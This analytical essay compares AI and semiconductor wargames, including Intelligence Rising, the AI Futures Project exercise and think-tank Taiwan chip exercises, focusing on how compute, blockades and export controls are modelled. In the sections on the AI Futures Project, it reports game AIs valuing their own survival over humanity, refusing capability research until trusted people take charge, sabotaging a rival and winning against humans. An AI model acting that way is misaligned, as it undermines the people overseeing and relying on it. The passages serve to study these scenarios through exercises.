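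No team chose to delay deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost all the games. This finding is harder to dismiss, because the rules allowed teams to wait and many players already cared about AI safety. But they also knew that the session was nearly over, that a rival might win if they waited, and that a bad roll would harm no one in real life.

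Players were more willing to stop at an earlier stage, and in some games they paused development before anyone had built transformative AI. The facilitators say that this frequently led to better outcomes. In one online game, China gained a decisive advantage through cyber power and then spent years checking its system before full deployment. By then, no rival could overtake it. I would guess competition explains more of the study's result than indifference to safety does, but recollections of 43 games aren't enough to establish this.

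### Taiwan and the separate compute mechanism

Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development in these games but didn't stop it, and they caused instability and mistrust. In the study's example, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports, research at American companies slows, and the American response lowers global stability, a shared score that starts at seven out of ten. If the score reaches zero, everyone loses.

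One would expect a blockade to slow the American companies' research in the game, because a single number covers their researchers, data and compute. The facilitator decides how much of that research capacity they lose, and it would be strange to take all of it when the blockade affects only the supply of chips. If a laboratory loses two of its six points, its chance of finishing a single project falls from 91 to 80 per cent. That may be close to the truth, because installed chips keep working during a blockade. But the result depends on the facilitator's own estimate of the damage, so the games can't confirm that estimate.

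Players fought over chips even though their sheets didn't list any. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that compute became highly contentious in most games. In around a third of the most recent games, it was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and took over TSMC's factories. Western companies suffered a significant setback, and China sometimes gained compute if it could restart production.

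Facilitators assumed that TSMC's Arizona plants would be producing chips by 2026 or 2027, and a later date would have made the loss worse. They judged that Taiwan was important but generally did not decide the game. Exercises devoted to Taiwan's chip industry can examine such a loss in more detail.

Compute mattered so much that the designers added a separate mechanism for it at a participant's request. The study describes this mechanism in one sentence, and a table lists compute as a game mechanic next to the moves on Taiwan. Neither gives a unit, a starting amount for each team or a rule for turning chips into research, and the study doesn't identify the games that used the mechanism. A separate count could let a blockade reduce a team's chips without reducing its number of researchers, but whether the designers' version works this way is not public.

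### Versions since the study

In 2023 the designers also introduced a "Policy Tree", based on research into how to govern the most advanced AI. The study leaves out the games that used it, so its findings describe an older version, even though the last of its 43 games took place in July 2024. CSER lists five versions for different audiences, including a board game and a free-form role-play for large groups, so two organisations that have both played Intelligence Rising may have used quite different rules.

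In 2024 the contributors transferred the game to a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, whose main activity is running it. The charity had an income of about £306,000 in the year to April 2025, according to Open Charities' *Technology Strategy Roleplay*. A 2026 documentary is also called *Intelligence Rising*, but the British Council credits the wargame in it to Marc Warner, who is not among the team members named in the study.

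Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reports that by 2025 the company teams could be OpenAI or DeepSeek, with Google or another company added for larger groups. A full game took four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work".

The new teams address one of the study's criticisms, that the game concentrated on giant companies while start-ups were developing the most innovative AI. But they also make the budget rule harder to justify. Alphabet can pay for data centres from the profits of its other businesses, while OpenAI depends on investors and cloud providers. On the published cards, a company's budget rises when it finishes a product, without anyone outside the company having to agree.

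## The AI Futures Project exercise, which tracks shares of the world's compute

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit organisation that forecasts the development of AI, runs a tabletop exercise whose story spans no more time than one turn of Intelligence Rising. The exercise also treats compute separately from researchers and data. Its organisers and players describe each side's strength as its share of the world's compute.

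The exercise is closely tied to *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in April 2025. By the end of 2027 in the scenario, AI systems have taken over AI research and reached superintelligence, meaning they far surpass the best humans at almost everything. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario. The exercise now begins partway through that scenario, so a game that ends much as *AI 2027* does isn't independent support for the forecast.

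### Roles, rounds and the facilitator

The game starts in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers. China has stolen the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough chips run it, and both sides are using the model to speed up their research. The organisers start here because they think it is the last point in the scenario that is close to a robust prediction. They also expect governments to consider extreme moves only after this point.

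Compute matters from the first round because the theft leaves both sides with the same model. The side with more chips can run more copies of it and test more of the ideas they generate.

The exercise takes four hours and works for eight to fourteen players, who have included laboratory researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who described a session in June 2025, played the AI and sat opposite the players acting as the US President and the President's chief of staff. Another person played the whole AI safety community. Other sessions have had players for the laboratories, China and Europe.

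Each round lasts thirty minutes and covers a few months. A facilitator from the project guides the game, and the AI's abilities grow at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. The AI's values are set by a dice roll. Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity.

Most sessions end with superintelligence. Every session includes cyberattacks, Taiwan is sometimes a target for invasion, and a few sessions have escalated to a world war.

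### What is public about the compute rules

The AI Futures Project supplies the exercise on request but has not published its rules. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a reader asked Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, for a chance to learn them. Unpublished details include whether players see a table of compute, whether a lab's player divides its chips among uses or the facilitator assumes a division, and how much a larger share of compute speeds up a lab's research.

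Players' accounts show that control over compute can change without anyone buying a chip. In one game, a power struggle at an American laboratory made it important who physically controlled the computers and wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts work. In another, the American AI refused to do any more capability research until the laboratories put people it trusted in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. A laboratory with half the world's chips can get little research from them if its AI refuses to do it, and the facilitator then has to judge how much the refusal slows the laboratory down.

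Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* adapts the exercise to focus on animals, but chips still mattered when nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement played it in Warsaw in September 2025. Over four rounds in three hours, the United States tightened its export controls on chips, and China responded by speeding up its own chip production and making a deal with the European Union for components. These moves helped to drive the story towards war, but the account gives no quantities for them. Without quantities, an export control is mainly a hostile gesture, and nobody can tell whether China's response made up for the lost chips.

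### The forecast behind the game

The AI's abilities follow *AI 2027*, so that scenario's compute forecast is the closest thing to a public set of resource rules. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) measured compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. He expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, and the leading company's share to rise to between 15 and 20 per cent. China's share would stay at about 12 per cent, but China would combine most of its compute in one national effort.

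Dean also estimated how the leading laboratory would divide its compute:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
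| Total, in H100 equivalents | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

He called this division a best guess and was more confident about chip production and each company's share. The 2024 column may already be wrong, because it gives 40 per cent to training runs, while Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless much of the training in the 40 per cent never led to a released model.

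The largest change in the table is the growth in the share of compute for experiments. Dean reasoned that once AI systems do most of the research, ideas become plentiful and the compute to test them becomes scarce. He kept the share for running AI researchers at 6 per cent because more of them would only produce more ideas that had to wait for compute. A game that gave players research points for every extra AI researcher would leave out this limit, because players would never have to wait for compute to test their ideas.

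The share of the laboratory's compute that serves customers falls from a third to about an eighth. But the laboratory's total compute grows sixty-fold, so the number of chips serving customers rises from about 80,000 to about 2 million.

Safety research gets a very small share of the compute. Dean gave alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, 5 per cent of the compute for data generation, experiments and AI researchers in 2024, and 3 per cent in late 2027. Those three uses grow from 25 to 63 per cent of the laboratory's total compute over that period. Alignment's share of the total therefore rises slightly, from about 1.3 to 1.9 per cent, while the amount grows from roughly 3,000 to 280,000 H100 equivalents. Whether that counts as neglect depends on whether safety work has to keep up with capability research or needs some fixed amount of compute to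 succeed, which the forecast leaves open but game designers have to decide.

More chips account for only part of the acceleration in the scenario. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the leading company's compute roughly doubles, while the forecast speed of research rises from 4 times to 2,000 times what it would be without AI's help. If a facilitator follows these numbers closely, a laboratory that is one round ahead will beat a rival with considerably more compute. Shares of compute would then matter mostly because they affect who reaches the next level first.

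In February 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its forecast against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that compute was growing mostly at the predicted pace, with the largest training run as a possible exception. The project's best guess, though it was very unsure, was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. AI was speeding up research less than predicted, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. The forecast was therefore more accurate about how many chips companies would have than about what the chips would achieve, which is what a facilitator most needs to know.

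### The "Optimal China" game

A participant's account of the "Optimal China" variant most fully describes how compute shares affect play. In this variant, the Chinese government is competent and very worried about AI. It finds both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players act as they expect their real counterparts to act, and the AI player draws goals at random from a range that includes good, bad and mixed ones.

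One company's data centres ran about 20 per cent of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than half at one later point. The five largest AI factions held roughly 90 per cent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes a much less concentrated world at the end of 2025.

This concentration also determined which AIs needed a player. Kokotajlo argued that it was reasonable to represent the world's AIs as one to four factions, plus many minor ones that could cause trouble but had little power. In principle the game had thousands or millions of AI factions, because copies of one model can have different instructions and therefore different goals, but all the copies in one company's data centres had nearly the same system prompt and worked together. Human roles can depend on resources in a similar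 way. The Endgame originally included the European Union, but its players apparently found little to do.

A share of the AI population isn't quite the same as a share of compute. Two laboratories with equal numbers of chips will run very different numbers of AIs if one is serving customers and the other is in the middle of a training run. Kokotajlo used the two measures almost interchangeably, which is good enough for comparing the largest laboratories with everyone else but could mislead players in a close race.

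Getting from 20 per cent to half by buying chips is also difficult. Suppose the world starts with 100 units of compute and the leader has 20. At Dean's growth rate of 2.25 times a year, the world has about 184 units after nine months. Half of that is 92, so the leader would have to acquire 72 of the 84 new units, or 86 per cent. If missiles instead destroyed 60 of the 80 units that belonged to others, the leader would have half the world's compute without gaining any chips. A merger or a government order could also raise the leader's share to half. Players can't tell from the percentage alone which of these happened, although buying chips would leave the world with more than four times as much compute as the missile strikes would.

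### Why China had little to bargain with

The AIs won "Optimal China" easily. The same participant had earlier played a game in which the United States had the competent and worried government and led an international agreement to pause AI development. The humans won that game easily.

The participant traced the difference to what each country could expect if talks failed. The United States could carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its AI. China would then lose, so it was happy to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. In the earlier game China made a counterproposal, but economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In "Optimal China", where China proposed a pause, the United States could refuse and still expect to win. China could do better than the Americans on safety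 and put everything into closing the compute gap, and still have nothing to offer a leader who didn't worry about AI taking over.

Dean gives the leading American company 20 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2027, Google's advanced AI work 16, and xAI and China's national effort 12 each. If China offered to shut down its whole effort, the leader would still face Google and xAI, which together hold 28 per cent, more than two-thirds of the three rivals' compute. The American government can order all of its companies to stop at once, so its offer to stop is worth much more to China than China's is to the Americans.

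Kokotajlo agreed that China was in a difficult position but thought it could have played more boldly by pressing hard for a deal early on. He wanted to try the variant again to see whether China could win. He has a point, because a country's share of compute doesn't measure its ability to destroy other people's compute. Missiles destroyed data centres in this game, and a government that can credibly threaten such a strike has something to bargain with even if it owns few chips. But the threat might also start the war that China wanted to avoid.

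Two games are not enough to decide between these explanations. The AI's goals came from a random draw, so the AIs in the second game may have been more dangerous, and a different person playing China might have found an offer that worked.

The exercise also assumes that China's compute is unified. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision by the AI Futures Project, still gives 12 per cent as a reasonable estimate for China as a whole. But it reports no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in mid-2026 in the scenario. Dean estimated that the compute China devoted to developing advanced AI in late 2024 was only 2 or 3 per cent of the world's total. If Chinese companies are still competing with each other when the game begins, a player who starts with a single 12 per cent effort has more power than the real government would. A newer forecast for a scenario about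 Europe, also called *Compute Forecast*, draws on the project's unpublished projections. It puts about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute in the United States by the end of the decade, 15 per cent in China and 3 to 5 per cent in Europe. On those figures, China's bargaining position would improve very little over time.

### Missile strikes and the value of a month's production

In "Optimal China", non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more important, because a month of its production was now larger relative to the remaining stock.

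Dean's forecast of 60 million H100 equivalents for 2027 works out at 5 million a month. If all of these depend on Taiwan, which is a simplification, and the world has 100 million before the strikes, the effect looks like this:

| Stock destroyed | Stock left | One month's production, compared with stock left | Months to produce as much as the stock left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 5% | 20 |
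| Half | 50 million | 10% | 10 |
| Four-fifths | 20 million | 25% | 4 |

Before the strikes, a country that seized all of Taiwan's chip production would need twenty months to match the existing stock, far longer than the game lasts. Once the strikes have removed four-fifths of that stock, the country would need four months, or one or two rounds, to match what is left. The strikes therefore give a country with few chips a much stronger reason to invade, even though Taiwan produces no more than before.

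But the strikes also destroy buildings, cooling and power connections, and new chips are useless without them. If the surviving data centres are full, most of Taiwan's chips would sit in warehouses, and a site with spare power would be more valuable than more chips. A facilitator who counts only chips will overvalue Taiwan in the months after such an attack.

The participant pointed out that something similar could happen in peacetime if researchers found a far more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip. Existing chips would quickly lose much of their value, and whoever could get the new ones would pull ahead. The buildings and power lines would survive, so the new chips could be running much sooner than after a missile strike.

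### How timing changes what compute is worth

"Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence. By Epoch AI's estimates of lead times, chips bought in the first round would arrive before the game ended, but a new data centre or chip factory would be ready only if construction had begun before the game started. Players who want more compute have to rent it, take it over or merge with someone who has it. This is especially hard on China, whose plan to close the compute gap depends on construction.

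The right length for the game is disputed. The February 2026 review estimated that overall progress was running at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, it calculated that the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the project, also expected this period to take about two years, while Kokotajlo expected about one. Later in 2026 the project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. If the game covered two years rather than nine months, a data centre that China started in the first round could open before the end, and construction would become a serious strategy instead of being close to a waste of money.

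Short rounds let players interrupt a training run. In the forecast, the leading company trains a model called Agent-2 from April 2026 to March 2027, Agent-3 from March to August 2027, and Agent-4 from August to December 2027. All three runs would fit inside a single two-year turn. With rounds of about three months, players meet while Agent-3 is still in training and can decide to continue, stop or move some of the chips elsewhere.

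Dean's figures imply that this run uses about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. Suppose the first round ends in June with two months of training left, and the company's player moves half of these chips, more than a million H100 equivalents, to safety tests. The remaining training then takes four months, so Agent-3 is ready at the end of October instead of August.

Whether the leader can accept the delay and stay ahead depends on how far behind its rivals are. *AI 2027* assumed a lead of three to nine months, so the leader could give up two months and stay in front. By February 2026, the AI Futures Project thought the real gap between the top American companies was zero to two months, so the same decision would use up the whole lead. Even three-month rounds are too long to show such a small lead reliably, and they can produce the same kind of tie as the two-year turns in Intelligence Rising.

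A laboratory also loses less by stopping a run early than it once would have. Dean expected almost all training in 2027 to be further work on the large model from 2026, so a laboratory that stops halfway still has a usable model that is better than the one it started with. A rule under which an interrupted run produces nothing would make players too reluctant to stop.

Training may hold back even a laboratory whose AIs do research extremely fast. Until 2026 the project's forecasting model left out the time needed to retrain an AI with newly discovered methods. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added the leading model's training run, and its forecasts showed a somewhat slower rise to superintelligence. The change also made it possible to estimate the effect of policies that cut the compute available for AI development. For a player who wants to slow a rival, this result strengthens the case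 for targeting the chips used for training, since a laboratory gains little from new ideas until it can train a model with them.

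## Exercises on chip shortages, Taiwan and export controls

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so players in AI games often end up fighting over the island. Several think tanks have built exercises around these factories. Most of the exercises have no AI laboratory among the players, and they cover chips for phones, cars and weapons as well as for AI. But they work out in detail what happens when a chip factory stops and how governments use chip sales to put pressure on other countries, which AI games usually leave to the facilitator.

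### When the Chips Are Down

*When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes a game that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran online in April 2021. Thirty people from government, industry and civil society played the United States, China and Taiwan. CNAS wanted to see how China might gain control of Taiwan's chip industry without starting a war, and how the United States and Taiwan could stop it.

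The scenario begins in January 2025, when the United States and China both still depend on Taiwan for advanced chips. After a political crisis over American support for Taiwan, three TSMC plants stop production for two months, causing a global shortage of leading-edge chips. Engineers find corrupted code, but nobody can tell whether the cause is a software failure or a cyberattack. The exercise then runs to 2029 in four one-year turns.

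For every action, a team decides what to do, which may be diplomatic, informational, military, economic or civil. It also names a target, such as a company or an industrial process in a particular country, and the effect it wants. In CNAS's example, China launches a cyberattack on the air filters of a TSMC plant in Hsinchu to prevent production of 2-nanometre chips, so the adjudicators know which plant to consider and which result to rule on. Players in The Endgame could also announce a cyberattack, but the game master had to work out its target and purpose.

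Actions change five indices. The moves in the last column are illustrations, not CNAS's own list.

| Index | What it measures | A move that might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Public sentiment | Support for a government and its leaders | Spreading rumours of shortages |
| Technology level | How much technology a country uses | A joint research programme |
| Health | The finances of a country's companies | Closing a market to a chipmaker |
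| Output | Chips made in a year | A cyberattack on a plant |
| Demand | Chips that customers in all sectors need and want | Subsidies for electric cars |

If the attack on the air filters succeeds, output falls while demand stays the same, so the shortage gets worse. TSMC loses sales, which damages the health of Taiwan's companies. Public sentiment may also fall, and CNAS let changes in sentiment affect a team's resources and capacity in later turns.

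CNAS staff decided which actions succeeded, using rules they had written while building a simplified model of the industry. The model gave extra weight to ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and to Japanese photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use to print circuits. Two teams acting together were more likely to succeed than one acting alone. Random events, often actions by countries or companies that nobody was playing, added new problems.

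In a game with one-year turns, the two-month halt at three plants removes only a sixth of their annual output, and the plants are running again long before the first turn ends. This small disruption suited CNAS, which wanted to study the political reaction. An AI game would also have to allow for the time it takes to install chips, so a laboratory might notice the gap in supply only after the plants had restarted.

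An exercise would also need to specify which buyers go without chips, because a single index of output doesn't show this. Suppose output falls from 100 to 95 while demand stays at 100. If AI companies outbid carmakers, the carmakers bear the whole shortage and AI research continues as before. If TSMC cuts every order equally, each laboratory loses 5 per cent of its new chips.

### What the three teams did

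The Taiwan team tried to make everyone else more dependent on TSMC. It wanted to give the United States a reason to defend the island, much as American dependence on oil gave the United States a reason to protect the Gulf states. It also tried to keep China buying from TSMC so that Chinese chipmakers would not grow into rivals. It offered European countries a stake in the industry.

The China team relied mostly on economic measures, according to extracts from CNAS's report in Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*. It offered conditional access to Chinese markets, paid for joint research and tried to attract foreign talent. It also kept restrictions on Taiwan's farm exports and tourism, and bought stakes in TSMC and ASML to get chips on better terms. It used military force only to support these moves or to distract from them.

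The American team wanted TSMC to share technology and build leading-edge plants abroad. Taiwan refused, and the negotiations left relations worse than before. The American team also wanted to bring Taiwanese chip engineers to safety in the United States, but Taiwan feared losing them permanently. *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (Barnes, 2022) quotes Becca Wasser, who helped design and lead the game, as saying that whatever the United States tried by itself "really fell flat".

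CNAS (2022) concluded that neither Taiwan nor the United States could stop Chinese coercion alone, and that their conflicting interests gave China openings. The finding about conflicting interests is more convincing because it came from players who had been expected to cooperate. The failure of unilateral action is harder to interpret, since CNAS wrote rules that gave joint actions a better chance of success.

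CNAS played the game once and acknowledges that this shows only one possible future. A different Taiwan team might have traded its plants to the United States for a defence treaty.

### RAND's exercise and its missing good option

RAND gave its players much less influence over the story. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which every player was on the American side. One group represented the executive branch, another Congress and a third the industries that rely on chips. RAND's facilitators scripted China, Taiwan and the rest of the world because they wanted to show players the problem rather than give them an opponent to beat. Each group worked in a separate room with a diagram of the decisions ahead and some suggested options. The groups then met to compare their choices, and the facilitators ruled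 on whether those choices had worked.

Both of RAND's scenarios start in 2025. China demands unification, inspects all cargo to and from Taiwan, and bans the island from selling high-end chips to the United States.

In the peaceful scenario, Taiwan agrees after a year of debate. China takes over the plants without interrupting production, and its share of the world's high-end logic chips rises from 2 to 43 per cent. Skilled workers begin to leave the island, and the players must decide how to respond. The executive branch could restrict the flow of designs to the captured plants or admit more Taiwanese engineers. Congress could extend sanctions on China to Taiwan. Companies could comply with Washington or carry on as usual.

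In the contested scenario, Taiwan refuses to unify but asks the United States not to intervene. It stops selling high-end chips to anyone, hoping to appease Beijing without singling out Washington. At this point the government groups could ration the chips left in the American economy or try to cut off China's raw materials. China then blocks nearly all of Taiwan's fuel imports, and the factories close. The world loses 41 per cent of its capacity for high-end logic chips and 35 per cent for low-end ones. Companies could now invest in plants elsewhere or secretly evade the restrictions, while the government could encourage the country to use fewer chips.

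Martin and colleagues found no good short-term response in either scenario. They estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace Taiwan's capacity, even on optimistic assumptions about equipment, permits and workers. Players suggested stockpiling chips or recycling old ones, but a chip designed for one company's watch won't work in another's. The remaining choices were to accept China's terms, to endure years of economic depression or to go to war, and the designers had excluded war. (One passage of the report still lists breaking the quarantine by force among the options.)

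This conclusion follows mostly from the premises. If replacement plants take at least two years to build and the crisis begins before anyone has started building them, no group of players can find a quick remedy. The exercise is more informative about what the players knew and wanted. Many were surprised by how much the United States depended on Taiwan, and the government groups' first impulse was to ask for more analysis. In the peaceful scenario, industry thought hasty action by Washington was a greater danger than Chinese ownership of TSMC. In the contested scenario, it wanted the government to decide who got the remaining chips.

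RAND's reasoning also fits carmakers better than AI laboratories. A carmaker needs new chips for every car and has to stop production soon after its supplies run out. A laboratory would still have the chips it already used and could go on training models and serving customers. Stockpiling AI chips is also more practical because many companies' data centres can use the same type of chip, though stored chips lose value as better ones appear.

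The loss of new AI chips, however, would be larger than RAND's figure of 41 per cent, which covers all logic chips below 22 nanometres. Martin and colleagues put Taiwan's share at over 90 per cent for chips below 10 nanometres, the class that includes leading AI chips. If a designer used the 41 per cent figure in an AI game, laboratories would still get more than half of their new chips after losing Taiwan, when they should get less than a tenth.

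### Powering chip plants or homes

A factory can also stop because it has no electricity. In the summer of 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), another Washington think tank, ran an exercise called Energy Siege in Taipei with a Taiwanese university centre. FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan’s Energy Lifelines* (2025) reports on the exercise, in which five teams represented China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and a group of other partners. FDD held follow-on exercises with European officials in the United Kingdom and on Capitol Hill, according to its *Power Under Pressure* (2025).

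Taiwan imports about 98 per cent of its energy. It generates almost half of its electricity from liquefied natural gas and can store only a few weeks' supply of the gas. In the first scenario, China quietly pressed Qatar to delay gas shipments while its coast guard patrolled around the island. The second and third scenarios continued from there. American warships escorted fuel tankers in the second, while in the third the United States and its allies only issued a statement.

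FDD estimates that cutting gas supplies to a trickle would halve the capacity of Taiwan's grid. Ministers would then have to choose between supplying hospitals, schools and homes and supplying industry, including TSMC. As an invented example, suppose homes and essential services normally use 40 units of electricity and industry uses 60. If only 50 units are available and homes and essential services still get their full 40, industry gets 10. The government can share those 10 units among all factories or give them to the chip plants and close nearly all the others.

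In the second scenario, the Taiwan team put households and essential services first. It asked for electricity generation to be halved, suspended most industrial use, and expected export industries to be shutting down by the seventh day. Shutting down early saves fuel, since a fourteen-day supply of gas would last twenty-eight days if consumption were halved at once, but only twenty-one if it were halved after a week. Representatives of the chip industry warned about the long-term costs, and other players worried about investors' confidence and public morale.

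In the third scenario, Taiwan took a much milder first step, although it had less help. Its coast guard tried to keep a corridor open for up to two coal ships and one gas tanker a day. If that failed, the government planned to cut industrial power by at least 5 per cent. The difference may be reasonable, since some fuel was still arriving, but this is hard to check without a daily count of fuel stocks.

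The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) calculated the effects of each turn in its 26 games about a blockade of Taiwan. CSIS's *Report Launch* explains that the designers ran their models for one week of the story, told the players the results and repeated this for twenty weeks. They also calculated that if nothing got through the blockade, and Taiwan had moved further from coal and nuclear power and relied heavily on gas, electricity would fall to 20 per cent of normal by the eighth week. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chips, stops at that level. In the invented example above, 20 units would cover only half of what homes and essential services need, so the government would have no choice left to make about chip plants.

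A Taiwanese exercise in 2023, designed by the retired admiral Richard Chen, found that a blockade could stop chip plants after three months even if they had power, because some of the chemicals and gases they use expire. Participants expected customers for older types of chip to find other suppliers, but they expected orders for advanced chips to return once the plants reopened, DIGITIMES reports. An AI game therefore needs different rules for a blockade and for the destruction of the plants, because production can resume after a blockade once fuel and chemicals arrive, while rebuilding takes years.

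### Four ways to represent an export control

In many of these exercises, teams announce export controls. In Energy Siege, Taiwan tightened controls on chip exports to China. The United States, with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, announced a review of controls on chipmaking equipment. It also moved to widen the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. A game needs a more exact rule to determine how such a step affects the other side's compute, and there are at least four possibilities.

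A cap limits how many chips a country may buy, or how powerful they may be. A price rule raises the price of each chip but lets the country buy as many as it can afford. A delay makes the chips arrive later. A ban stops legal sales, and the designer then has to decide how many chips smugglers bring in.

Suppose China starts with 40 units of compute and normally buys 10 more each quarter, at a price of 10, with a budget of 100. Under the different rules, and ignoring what Chinese factories make, it would have:

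| Rule | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 80 | 120 |
| Price 25 per cent higher | 72 | 104 |
| Deliveries two quarters late | 60 | 100 |
| Cap of 5 a quarter | 60 | 80 |
| Ban, with 2 a quarter smuggled in | 48 | 56 |

The cap and the delay have the same effect in the first year. In the second year, the delayed chips arrive at the normal rate while the cap keeps reducing purchases, so the choice between them matters mainly in long games. The cap also leaves the Chinese player with 50 unspent every quarter, which could pay for domestic chip factories, whereas under the price rule the player spends the whole budget on imported chips.

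*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, includes a case study of a cap on chip performance. AI agents played the American and Chinese governments, chipmakers, laboratories, toolmakers, TSMC, the European Union and India. Most eventually favored adjusting the controls over keeping them unchanged. China's government favored keeping them because it could use them to promote self-reliance, and Taiwan did because its security depended on remaining indispensable.

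The agents formed 77 coalitions when they were free to choose their partners, and none spanned the US-China divide. When the designers required every agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did. These coalitions favoured free trade in chips below an agreed performance threshold, with each side checking the other's compliance, but excluded the most advanced chips. The designers had given each agent its actor's documented record and red lines, so the refusal to trade advanced chips may simply reflect positions the real governments had already taken.

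Lawfare's *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* describes an exercise that is the nearest example for a price rule. In the first of three one-year moves, the United States revised its tariffs to punish China's high-tech sectors and expanded financial sanctions, and China restricted exports of industrial inputs. Teams mistook defensive moves for attacks, and the conflict escalated quickly. A rule that only raised the price of chips would leave out this retaliation. Governments can also combine a price with a cap. In January 2026, the United States applied an export limit and a 25 per cent fee to some chips (CNAS, 2026).

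Controls on chipmaking equipment mainly cause delays. If the Netherlands stops selling machines to China, Chinese plants can keep using the ones they have, but new plants open later or with worse equipment. The effect on compute may not appear for several years, so in a game that covers nine months, such a control would be almost useless except as a threat or something to bargain with.

In June 2020, the consulting firm Wikistrat ran a game about an American embargo on China's technology sector, with forty experts playing political figures. Access Partnership's *Wargame on US Embargo on China's Technology Sector* presents the embargo as an extreme case. RAND's exercise begins with Beijing forbidding Taiwan to sell high-end chips to the United States. The options RAND suggested to companies included covertly evading such restrictions.

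To include smuggling, a designer needs an amount, a price and a chance of getting caught. The amount is very uncertain. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites news reports of evidence that smugglers brought between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, or $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server. In the table, raising the smuggled amount from 2 units a quarter to 5 would make the ban no stricter than the cap. An adjudicator who has to guess the amount during play can therefore undo the American team's policy by accident.

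### Do chips drive a crisis over Taiwan?

The CNAS game drew an objection that also applies to many AI games. The Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* accepts that chips matter a great deal to the world economy but denies that they explain Beijing's policy. China's leaders wanted Taiwan long before it had a chip industry. TSMC was founded in 1987, while the claim to the island goes back to the unfinished civil war and has become part of the Communist Party's case for its right to rule. The critique argues that Xi Jinping would almost certainly not accept Taiwan's permanent separation in return for a reliable supply of advanced chips.

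Bonny Lin of CSIS made a point similar to Barnes's. She said China would weigh the political and military downsides of an invasion, and that chips would not be among its top three considerations.

The exercises can't refute this, because none of them left China's motives open. CNAS set out to study control of the chip industry, began its game with a halt at three chip plants and used four of its five indices to track technology and chips, so its China team would naturally spend its time on chips. In RAND's exercise, China demanded unification for geopolitical reasons and used chips as leverage, which fits the critic's view, but the facilitators had scripted China's part. Energy Siege also assumed that Beijing's aim was political capitulation.

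A player who needs compute to win Intelligence Rising will invade Taiwan for its chip factories, whatever the real Chinese government would do. The invasions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw in the game are therefore weaker evidence for the other side than they seem.

The critic also complains that CNAS never explained how pressure short of war would give China control of the industry. Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes more specifically how this might happen. Chinese military exercises frighten off ships and aircraft, Taiwan runs low on food and fuel, TSMC's share price falls, and Chinese buyers offer to buy 51 per cent of the company. In the CNAS game, the China team bought a smaller stake in TSMC. But somebody in Taiwan still has to accept the offer, and the critic points out that Chinese pressure has repeatedly failed to get the decisions Beijing wants there.

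Even if chips are secondary, they could change a close decision. Suppose China's leaders value unification at 100 and the chip plants at 10, and put the harm from a war at 105. They would then invade only because of the plants, even though the plants are a small part of what they want. If they expect the fighting to destroy the plants, that gain disappears, and China would also lose the chips it buys from Taiwan, which is another reason not to attack.

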